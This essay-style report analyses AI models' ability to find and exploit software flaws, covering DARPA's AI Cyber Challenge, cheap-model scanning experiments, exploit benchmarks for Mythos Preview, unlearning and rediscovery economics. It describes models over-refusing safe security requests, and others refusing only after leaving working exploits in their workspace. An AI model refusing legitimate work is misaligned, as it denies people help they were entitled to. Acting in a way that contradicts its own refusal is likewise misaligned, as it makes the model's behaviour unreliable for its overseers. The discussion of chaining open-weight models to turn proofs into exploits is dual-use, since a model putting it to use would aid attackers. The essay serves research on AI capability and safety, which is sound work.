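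DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge moved to real open-source software and gave the teams access to language models. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran on their own for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them handmade imitations of past ones. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

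DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that it counted every successful submission as a task, whether it was a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 flaws they found. That is still cheap, but a proof only had to make the program misbehave, usually by crashing it, so the teams didn't need to produce a working exploit.

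Language models accounted for $82,000, less than a quarter of the spending. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined all seven systems and found that six used language models to write starting inputs for fuzzers. A model that has read the door program's code can write a well-formed maintenance pass, so the fuzzer can skip the 50 days of guessing. Five teams also had models write inputs to trigger suspected flaws, then used a fuzzer to finish the ones that nearly worked.

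The scores don't show how much the language models contributed. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and older kinds of program analysis, with models in supporting roles. It scored 70.1 points for proving flaws, second to the overall winner, Team Atlanta, which scored 79.6. Theori, which built its system around language models, scored 54.3. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes Theori's leader as saying that the system "would still function" without its non-AI part. Both approaches worked, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the final scores to how reliably the systems ran. They think one project that needed about a terabyte of disk space probably disabled two of the leading systems, including Theori's.

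These systems had a narrow purpose, but they included general-purpose models. Theori mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, all of which can also write essays or plan a holiday. The contest is therefore good evidence that AI systems well short of AGI can find flaws in real software, but weaker evidence that they can do so without any general ability.

General models can also build narrow tools for themselves. Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, asked an OpenAI model to find dangerous flaws in zlib, a widely used compression library (*GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, 2026). Experts had already reviewed zlib's code so thoroughly that reading it again was unlikely to reveal much. Earlier models tended to read it anyway, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built fuzzing tools without anyone telling it to. In the contest, engineers had made that choice for the systems.

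### AISLE's test of eight models

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE tested whether much cheaper models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, so it benefits if customers believe they don't need Anthropic's model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, who founded AISLE, describes giving eight models the one function that contained the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, along with notes on how the function handled data from the network. Each model got a single request and no tools.

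All eight models flagged the flaw and rated it as serious. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (short pieces of text). DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time, although the eight are often described as small models.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the right fix. Kimi K2 came close, but the other six models missed important parts. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

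Fort also tested models on a short piece of code that looked dangerous but was harmless. GPT-OSS-20b correctly classified it as harmless, while GPT-OSS-120b and many larger commercial models reported a flaw. Anthropic's newer models passed the test. Fort calls this pattern "jagged", because skill at one security task didn't predict skill at another, and larger or more expensive models weren't always better.

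Fort then told models which protections were missing and asked how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible outlines. None of the cheaper models thought of the ingenious way Mythos Preview had found to get around a shortage of space in its exploit. Several suggested other ways, which Fort didn't test. The experiment therefore covers only reasoning about exploits, and Fort accepts that frontier models may have a real lead in writing ones that work.

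### Selected code, hints and false alarms

The main objection is that Fort had already done most of the searching. FreeBSD's core contains millions of lines of code, and he gave the models the one function that contained the flaw. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum thread, compared this to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort also gave the models hints. His OpenBSD prompt suggested considering what happens when numbers wrap round past their maximum, which is a central part of the OpenBSD flaw. He acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve searching entirely on their own.

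Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this objection. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest too. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, and ran each model eight times per file. On the FreeBSD file, Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven runs, but only after blaming something else. GPT-5.4 reported it as the main finding in two runs and missed it in six. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, both models and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the nature of the flaw in all eight runs. Supplying only the relevant code therefore made a large difference even to some of the strongest models then on sale.

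The rest of the set-up also matters. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. But The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that another company, Vidoc Security, paired the model with a coding agent and reproduced the flaw in all three runs. GPT-5.4 failed in all three of its runs.

False alarms are a separate problem. After Fort published his results, a reader gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but also the repaired version in 12 of 18.

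Suppose a company scans 100,000 functions, of which 100 are faulty, with a model that flags every faulty function and two-thirds of the sound ones. It gets about 66,700 alarms, and only one in 667 is real. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a repaired function looks more like a faulty one than ordinary code does. But even if the model flagged only 1% of sound functions, ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

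### What the surrounding system adds

Fort replied that the model doesn't have to select which files to check. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase through the same three stages. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. It then uses the briefing to look for flaws, and finally reviews each finding several times, during which it can search the rest of the code. Because the model is cheap enough to run on every file, there is no need to predict which files matter.

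Fort tested the scanner on the entire FreeBSD file, before and after the repair. Three of the models had also been in his test of false alarms, so the results show roughly what the scanner changed:

| Model | Flaw found, function alone | False alarms on repaired function | Flaw found, whole file in scanner | False alarms on repaired file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
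| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

False alarms fell from four in nine to one in nine, but the models found the flaw in only six of nine runs, down from all nine. The scanner's scores cover only alarms about this flaw, so they don't show how many other false reports it produced. Fort's benchmark also left out the harder OpenBSD flaw.

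Fort then ran the scanner on FreeBSD's entire kernel, using GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model OpenAI offered. The kernel is the core of the operating system and has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. Fort checked the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same part of the system as the flaw Anthropic had showcased. Another was a memory bug about 26 years old, whose severity was still undecided when Fort wrote. He said the weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, cost under $100.

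This answers the objection about pre-selected code well, at least for simpler flaws. It is weaker evidence that a tiny model can do the whole job, because more capable AI and a human expert sorted the real flaws from the rest.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, and both at first appeared to miss the showcase flaw. Gemma's output described a safety check that wasn't in the code. When clearbluejar repeated the test on the faulty file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further runs. The other model, GPT-OSS-20b, kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeated reviews. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a cheap model can't find a flaw, since running it again costs little.

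Repetition didn't eliminate false alarms. Gemma's first run ended with 30 findings judged valid, but only one was a real defect. Clearbluejar, who sells a course on such methods, added a stage that asked the model whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. That cut the list to five, and in a separate check the new stage kept the showcase flaw five times out of five. The model was the same, so the improvement came entirely from the system.

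A good system also helps larger models. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow in which one AI agent reads a log of the work so far and decides which specialised agent should act next. The workflow found new zero-days with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. This is evidence that discovery doesn't depend on one restricted model, but because all three are large general models, it isn't evidence that discovery takes little general ability.

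### AISLE's public record

AISLE also points to flaws that its commercial system has found. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts 23 previously unknown flaws disclosed in three releases of OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web, between September 2025 and April 2026. AISLE found 20 of them. Some were more than 25 years old and had survived large-scale fuzzing, including by OSS-Fuzz. In the April release, the OpenSSL project credited AISLE with five flaws. It also credited Anthropic with one of those five, which AISLE had reported 63 days before Anthropic did. For FreeBSD, Fort counts three flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in March and April. He also claims that AISLE found at least five flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool in which Mythos Preview had found one.

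Anyone can check these credits in the projects' public advisories, which makes them much better evidence than a company's private benchmark. But they don't show how much time or money each company spent searching, and they leave out flaws that either company had not yet disclosed. Fort also chose which projects to compare.

AISLE uses a range of models, which have included Anthropic's, so its record isn't that of a tiny model either. Its cheap scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE found in the second half of 2025, and Fort expects that approach to miss many of the more complex logical mistakes. The record is strong evidence that a specialised system can rival Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show how little general ability such a system needs.

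### How small a model can be

Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, looked for a lower limit on model size for a different kind of task. They tested seven open-source models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters on two programming jobs that an attacker might want done after breaking in. Only the largest model did both reliably. With the most helpful instructions, it succeeded at least once in five attempts in 99% of cases or more. Models with 360 million and 500 million parameters had limited success.

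This suggests a threshold between 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but only one model was above it. The researchers also found that size alone didn't explain success, and that describing a job as a series of explicit steps helped a lot. Still, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can run on an ordinary laptop, so any minimum size for writing simple attack code is very low. The jobs were ones an attacker would do after breaking in, so the study doesn't cover finding flaws or developing exploits.

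### Discovery, exploits and whole attacks

Narrow systems have achieved the most in discovering vulnerabilities. Fort compares discovery to looking for lost keys in an enormous building, where a hundred competent people checking every room can do as well as one genius who guesses where to look. Thousands of cheap runs can each examine one file without relying on results from the others. For flaws that cause crashes, a machine can also check the answer. This approach works less well for subtle flaws like the one in OpenBSD, and for violations of unwritten rules.

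Exploit development is harder to divide up, because each step usually depends on the one before. Mayhem's exploits are the best evidence that a narrow system can develop them, but they worked on simplified programs. AISLE says it doesn't build exploits, and no small model in these tests produced a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw. Frontier general models are far ahead at exploiting modern browsers.

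Whether a whole attack requires general ability depends on how much people decide in advance. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom on each. It had no intelligence. It used a leaked exploit, developed by the US National Security Agency, to attack every vulnerable machine it could reach. But it couldn't have searched an unfamiliar network for one particular file. None of the narrow systems described here has carried out an attack of that kind. The models that completed AISI's simulated company network were all general-purpose.

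## General ability without hacking ability

Suppose the manager of the office building has an AI agent maintain the door program. To repair the expiry check, the agent has to work out what the code does when a pass has no date, which is also what a thief needs to know. If skill at programming always brings skill at hacking, every improvement in general ability makes AI a better weapon, and nobody could build an AGI that was unable to hack. But if developers can separate the two skills, they could sell a very capable assistant that is of little use to a thief.

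Fuzzers and simple scanners show that a system with little general ability can find flaws. It is harder to test whether a system can have general ability without hacking ability, because nearly all the evidence comes from models whose developers wanted them to program well.

### Where Mythos Preview's skills came from

According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic's position is that it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to hack. They add that the general improvements behind its hacking skills also made it better at repairing flaws. Anthropic later similarly described Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model without specific training for hacking tasks, and said that any hacking skill it had probably came from general improvements.

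The contrary hypothesis is that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on attacks. It could have used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hacking suits this method because a program can easily check whether an attack worked, even when the attack was hard to find. Open-source software offers a very large supply of practice targets. Anthropic also had sandboxes and harnesses from training its models to program, and it could have turned the hacking tests from its safety checks into training tasks.

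The pattern of results fits this hypothesis too. Mythos Preview improved most at hacking, less at programming, and even less in most other areas. A larger model usually gets somewhat better at many things, so a much larger gain in one skill suggests training aimed at it. But this is an inference from public results, without inside knowledge of the company.

A spike can also appear when general ability crosses a threshold. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and grades the worst crash each run causes, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Claude Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 in at most 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, tier 3 once and tier 5 never. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2, a little over twice as many, and reached tier 5 on ten programs.

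This could happen without special training, because gains in reliability multiply over the steps of an exploit just as they do over the steps of AISI's simulated attack. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 55% of the time will finish about 0.25% of exploits. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 35%, nearly 140 times as many. The number of Firefox exploits rose by a smaller factor, from 2 with Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview.

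The Firefox jump also reflects less variety than it suggests, because almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. When testers removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could exploit four distinct flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so none of these exploits could have taken over a normal copy of Firefox on its own.

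The best evidence about where the skills came from would be a list of the training tasks, showing which, if any, rewarded the model for breaking into something. The system card describes the training too generally to show this. Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to produce an assistant with the intended values. That description is consistent with both explanations. The phrase "explicitly train" is also ambiguous, because a company could train a model to find and repair flaws, or to solve hacking puzzles, without considering this training to attack.

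Anthropic could settle the matter by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, leaving every security task out of one copy's training, and comparing how well they hack. Snapshots saved during training offer weaker evidence. Epoch AI found that an early snapshot of Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Much of the lead therefore seems to have come from the later stages of training, which counts against the model's size as the only explanation. But the improvement could have come from more practice at ordinary programming rather than practice at attacks.

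If hacking ability instead comes mainly from direct training, other developers should be able to bring existing open-weight models to a similar level by April 2027, about a year after Mythos Preview's announcement. In July 2026, Kimi K3 still couldn't take full control in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. A later success would show that direct training is enough, but not that Anthropic used it.

The dispute matters because it affects whether a developer can separate general ability from hacking ability. If the hacking skills came from practice at attacks, a developer could avoid many of them by leaving that practice out, but if they came from better programming ability, the model would have them anyway.

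### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's cyber index gives each model a single score. Few models have results for all its tests, so Epoch AI can't just average them. Its method comes from item response theory, which places the models' ability and the tests' difficulty on the same scale. In a simple version, a model of ability *θ* is expected to score 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*))) on a test of difficulty *d*, where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then searches for the values of *θ*, *d* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Two models with results for different tests can still have comparable index scores, as long as enough other models have results for both tests.

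The formula also helps explain why some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. On a much easier test, where the first model is four units above the difficulty, the scores are 98.2% and 99.3%. The gap in ability is the same, but the gap in scores shrinks from 23 points to 1.1. Several of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated, and some of the comparisons used the early snapshot.

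Epoch AI also adjusted for tasks that no model could complete. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code under the default test conditions, so Epoch AI treated a score of 65% as perfect. Only one benchmark in the index is explicitly about defence.

The April version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but both models were probably ahead of the trend. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-bench, which involves stealing simulated cryptocurrency.

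A lead in hacking suggests a separate hacking ability only if the model didn't have a similar lead in everything else. Anthropic used a version of Epoch AI's method to build an index of general ability from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic found that its models' scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the most recent period as before, depending on where it placed the start of that period. Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend, but its score had large error bars because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it.

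If scores rise 1.86 times as fast as before for eight months, the newest model ends up about seven months ahead of the old trend (0.86 × 8). So Mythos Preview's general lead could have been as large as its hacking lead. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the indexes use different tests. Anthropic's trend line also covers only its own models, so it doesn't show a general lead for GPT-5.5. Still, the two figures give little reason to think that Mythos Preview was much further ahead in hacking than in general ability.

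Even a perfect correlation between the two indexes wouldn't prove that the abilities are inseparable. Among children, shoe size and reading ability rise together because both increase with age, but children's feet grow whether or not they learn to read. Similarly, newer AI models are trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, and their developers use all of these to improve programming and hacking at once. Since the correlation only describes ordinary training, someone would have to train a model without one ability and test whether the other suffers. General indexes also include programming tests, so part of the correlation may come from measuring the same skill twice.

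One model that programmed very well but couldn't hack would be better evidence than many models that fit the pattern. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes what may be such a model, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that Meta built for programming. Meta says it rivals larger models on software engineering tests, but its hacking results were similar to or below those of three other open-weight models. It solved 10 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, the same number as Qwen3-Coder, which has 15 times as many parameters. This is weak evidence, though, because none of the four models was very good at hacking. None could fully break into any of ten practice machines, so the tests were unlikely to reveal a real gap.

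### From a crash to full control

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public benchmark was hard enough to measure how well it developed exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reported Mythos Preview's results on two new academic benchmarks and on an updated version of SCONE-bench, which Anthropic had helped to create.

ExploitBench divides exploit development into 16 capabilities, arranged in five tiers from reaching the faulty code to running anything the attacker wants. Each model gets a vulnerable version of a browser component and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. A program checks every capability, so no person or AI has to judge whether the exploit worked. ExploitBench ran each model on each flaw three times with occasional prompts to keep going or finish up, and three times without them.

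In ExploitGym, each model had two hours per flaw, with some standard defences switched off. The version of SCONE-bench contained 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency under fixed rules. Thieves exploited all 12 after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the attacks.

| Test and measure | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
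| ExploitBench: flaws used to gain full control | 21 of 41 | 0 for every other model with the same harness |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved using the named flaw | 157 of 898 | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved using any flaw | 226 of 898 | 36 for Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench: simulated money stolen | $35 million | about $20 million for the next-best Anthropic model |

Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and has an interest in these results, which support its decision to restrict the model. But ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts. One of them, Seunghyun Lee, was struck by an exploit that worked almost every time on a flaw whose public exploits were unreliable. Lee and another expert had once discussed the plan it used and dismissed it as too complex.

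The tiers are more useful than the totals for judging whether hacking ability can be separated from general ability. All the language models could trigger the browser flaws. Only models released since Opus 4.6 made any progress beyond that, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the walled-off memory meant to contain such flaws. Triggering a flaw is a normal part of debugging, because a programmer has to reproduce a crash before repairing it. Escaping that memory is much less useful for repairs. If developers can remove any part of hacking ability without damaging ordinary programming, it is probably these later steps.

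### Where defence and attack part

CyberDualEval's three phases (explanation, proof of concept and exploit) follow the same path. In the office building, the manager's engineer and the thief both have to learn that the program skips the expiry check. Both may then want to open a lock on a workbench, the thief to confirm that his idea works and the engineer to have a test for her repair. After that, the engineer rewrites the check, while the thief starts forging a pass.

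The line between safe and risky falls within the second phase. Saebo and colleagues counted a proof of concept as safe if it only reached the faulty code or had a limited effect, and as risky if it gave an attacker a powerful tool or a finished attack. They found 157 safe proofs and 273 risky ones. Even security experts sometimes disagreed about where a proof belonged. When two of the three experts graded the same proof, they agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time, and on the exact grade only 52.5% of the time.

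The researchers tested ten models and checked whether the answers worked on a subset of the tasks. The three open-weight models, which rarely refused, succeeded on 62 to 68% of the safe requests and 59 to 64% of the risky ones, so they were almost as good at helping attackers as defenders. The comparison is rough, because the models had to find the flaw themselves in the first phase but received a description of it in the other two. Still, the results show no sign of a model that helps defenders well but fails when the work becomes an attack.

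Companies that sell closed models mostly deal with this by blocking requests, and 99.5% of the refusals by those models came from filters or automatic switches to another model. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including the 157 safe ones. Saebo and colleagues score this behaviour by adding the share of safe requests a model accepts to the share of risky ones it refuses, then subtracting 1. A model that perfectly followed the rule "explain flaws but do nothing else" would accept 430 of 587 safe requests and refuse all 703 risky ones, for a score of 0.733. GPT-6 Astra came close, at 0.724, but it refused more than a quarter of the safe requests.

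The models that made finer distinctions made them badly. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safe proofs and 13% of the risky ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safe proofs (93%) than of the risky ones (76%). In 12 cases, these two models refused only after leaving a working proof or exploit in their workspace. A filter that triggers only once an attack looks different from a repair may trigger after most of the work is done.

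### Taking the ability out

A developer could instead try to build a model that can't hack, so that there is nothing to block. One method is to filter documents about attacks out of the training data. This would remove instructions for known exploits. But a model that programs well has to learn how software uses memory and how computers exchange messages, and much of hacking consists of reasoning from those facts. There is also nothing to filter out for flaws that nobody has described, such as the 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD before Mythos Preview found it.

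Another method, unlearning, changes a trained model so that it does badly on a chosen subject but keeps its other abilities. Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark in 2024 to measure hazardous knowledge and test unlearning as a way of reducing it. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions, some about hacking. Saebo and colleagues call it mainly a proxy for knowledge, since picking the right answer about an attack is different from carrying one out.

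Meta gave its four models both kinds of test, and the results show how far apart they can be:

| Model | Hacking questions in WMDP | Cybench challenges solved | Average steps completed on practice machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 53.7% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 41.9% |

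The model with the most knowledge solved the fewest Cybench challenges, and the one with the least solved the most. Knowledge may still help, since the difference was only four challenges and the more knowledgeable models got further on the practice machines. But a low WMDP score after unlearning is weak evidence that a model can't hack. The model might have lost facts that it could work out again from the source code, or look up if it had a web browser.

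Removal also has to last through whatever users do to the model afterwards. If a company publishes the parameters, an attacker can train the model further on hacking tasks and may recover what the developer removed. Meta didn't test this for its Code World Model because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. A closed model is easier to protect, since the company decides what further training to allow.

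Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, shortly after Mythos Preview, and wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking capabilities. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 was much better at coding than Opus 4.6 and scored 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents, up from 57.1%. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged it more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar at hacking.

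The test scores of Opus 4.7 are only weak evidence that hacking ability was selectively removed. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, it scored 73.1%, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6. Its score on a test of web research fell much more, from 83.7% to 79.3%, even though the stated reduction concerned only hacking. Scores on individual tests can evidently drop between versions for other reasons. The reduction was also incomplete, since Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview that could exploit one of the contracts in Anthropic's SCONE-bench tests.

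The training may have lowered the hacking score by more than 0.7 points, because better programming would normally have raised it. If better programming would have added five points, for example, the training removed almost six. Ordinary coding improved, but it might have improved more without the training. To measure both effects, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model that didn't receive the training.

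Opus 5 comes closer to a useful separation between finding flaws and exploiting them, apparently without any attempt to remove an ability. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic found the model could identify flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but exploited them much less often. On the Firefox test, it had almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5, but its rate of complete exploits was only about halfway between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. On ExploitBench and ExploitGym, it was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when both had six. This suggests that a model can be good at finding flaws and weaker at exploiting them, although the difference seems to be one of degree.

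Such a model would suit defenders, who need to find flaws more than they need finished exploits. It would be a safer product only if attackers couldn't get the missing ability elsewhere. But when Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models the most advanced proofs of concept, the models almost always turned them into working exploits. An attacker could use one model to find and demonstrate a flaw, then turn the result into an exploit with another model that anyone can download.

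## How far finding flaws first can protect systems

An attacker can pair a model that finds flaws with one that exploits them, but defenders can use the first kind of model too. They can look for flaws already in the code and fix them before anyone attacks. Defenders have a head start, because selected partners usually get the most capable models before criminals do. How well this protects systems depends on whether defenders find the same flaws that attackers would have found, and on how many of the flaws they find are then fixed on the machines at risk.

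### A million flaws

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson gave a pessimistic answer to the first question. He imagined a product the size of Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for a way into a British Army computer. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and far more hours.

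If testers find bugs at random, the chance that *T* hours of search will turn up a particular bug is 1 − e^(−*T*/*m*), where *m* is the average time it takes to find. Paddy's chance of finding any particular bug in a year is one in a million, so with a million bugs he expects to find one a year. Anderson gave Brian 10 million hours and 100,000 finds, but at these rates 10 million hours would produce only about 10,000. With 100 million hours, Brian would find about 95,000, which is close to Anderson's number. Even then, after searching 100,000 times as long as Paddy, Brian would have only a 9.5% chance of having found the bug Paddy found.

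Even after ten years at the same pace, when Brian has found 63% of the bugs and Paddy has found about ten, the chance that Brian knows all ten of Paddy's is about 1%. Anderson concluded that attack is simply easier than defence.

The result depends heavily on the number of bugs. Anderson notes that if only 1% of them affect security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers, or people to trade with, to expect to find one useful bug a year. If the product has only 100 such bugs, his chance of finding any of them in a year is one in 10,000. Brian's chance of having found a particular bug is still 9.5%, but Paddy is much less likely to have one to exploit.

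### Faster searching for both sides

The model can include AI as a multiplier on everyone's hours. In the table below, Brian finishes his search and repairs everything he finds before Paddy starts, and AI speeds up both men equally.

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs Brian finds | Bugs Paddy then expects to find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95,000 | 0.9 |
| 10 times | 632,000 | 3.7 |
| 50 times | 993,000 | 0.3 |
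| 100 times | 999,955 | 0.005 |

A tenfold speed-up helps Paddy, because more than a third of the bugs remain and he can search ten times as much code. A hundredfold speed-up almost stops him, because Brian has found nearly all the bugs. Paddy breaks even at a speed-up of about 37 times. A better model that everyone can use might therefore make security worse for a while and then much better, even if it never directly favours the defender.

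But Brian has to repair nearly a million bugs for this to work. If he repairs only 1% of what he finds, Paddy can expect about 99 bugs at the hundredfold speed. Programmers, and the AI systems that now write code with them, also keep adding new flaws, so Brian has to keep searching.

### Easy flaws and shared tools

Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, which helps the defender at first. Suppose 10,000 of the million bugs are a thousand times easier to find than the rest. In 1,000 hours, Paddy now expects to find ten easy bugs and one hard one. In his 100 million hours, Brian finds practically all the easy bugs, so he already knows roughly 92% of the bugs Paddy would find. Once Brian fixes the bugs he has found, the number Paddy can expect to find falls from 11 to 0.9.

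Brian then needs almost 700 million more hours to halve the number of hard bugs that remain. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* cites work by Brady and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion, that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs are gone. A bug-hunting program may therefore look very successful in its first months and achieve little afterwards with the same effort.

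Both sides may also use the same AI model, which will tend to find the same flaws whoever runs it. If 80% of the flaws Paddy finds are ones the model finds on almost any run, Brian already has those. With a 9.5% chance of having found each of the others, he knows about 82% of what Paddy finds. But the same model can produce different results on different runs. Anthropic's team ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD to get its best finding there, and an attacker who ran it a thousand more times could find something else. The attacker can also switch to a different model.

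### Rescorla's doubts and Ozment's reply

Rescorla, writing in the mid-2000s, questioned whether finding flaws did any measurable good. Imagine a researcher who discovers a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. If she reports it, the vendor releases a patch, attackers learn about the flaw, and some of them break into machines whose owners haven't installed the patch. Call the damage from these public attacks *P*. If she keeps quiet, there is no damage unless an attacker finds the flaw himself, which happens with probability *p*. He then uses it secretly and causes damage *S* until somebody notices, after which the public attacks follow as before. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

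*p*(*S* + *P*) > *P*

If secret and public attacks do equal damage, reporting a flaw does more good than harm only when an attacker has more than a 50% chance of finding it. But if owners install patches so quickly that public attacks do a tenth as much damage as secret ones, a chance of just over 9% is enough. The case for reporting flaws therefore depends on how quickly owners install patches as well as on how often attackers rediscover flaws.

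Rescorla thought *p* was probably low. He fitted statistical models to records of past flaws and couldn't rule out that people keep finding them in a program at a constant rate for years. A constant rate would mean the supply of flaws is so large that removing some barely reduces it, and that two people seldom find the same one.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied that Rescorla's data were too poor to test this. The database Rescorla used left out many flaws and often had the wrong date for when a flaw first appeared or was found. Ozment instead traced the history of flaws in one version of OpenBSD. Two of his models fitted the data and indicated that the supply of flaws was shrinking, although he accepted that other models might fit without showing it shrink. A larger study he wrote with Stuart Schechter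 found that the decline began later and was slower, but that people were still reporting fewer flaws in the old code over time.

A falling number of reports can also mean that people have stopped looking, or that they have found everything their methods can find. One of the two mistakes behind OpenBSD's 27-year-old flaw was already in the code when Ozment did his study. The flaws that matter are those that current methods can find, and a better method can suddenly bring many more within reach.

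### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers have tried to measure rediscovery directly, with very different results.

| Study | What it counted | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Flaws in Microsoft's bulletins, 2002–2004, with more than one credited finder | just under 8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Flaws in a private stockpile that outsiders disclosed within a year | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 3.5% |
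| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox, 2012–2016 | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2015–2016 | 21.9% |

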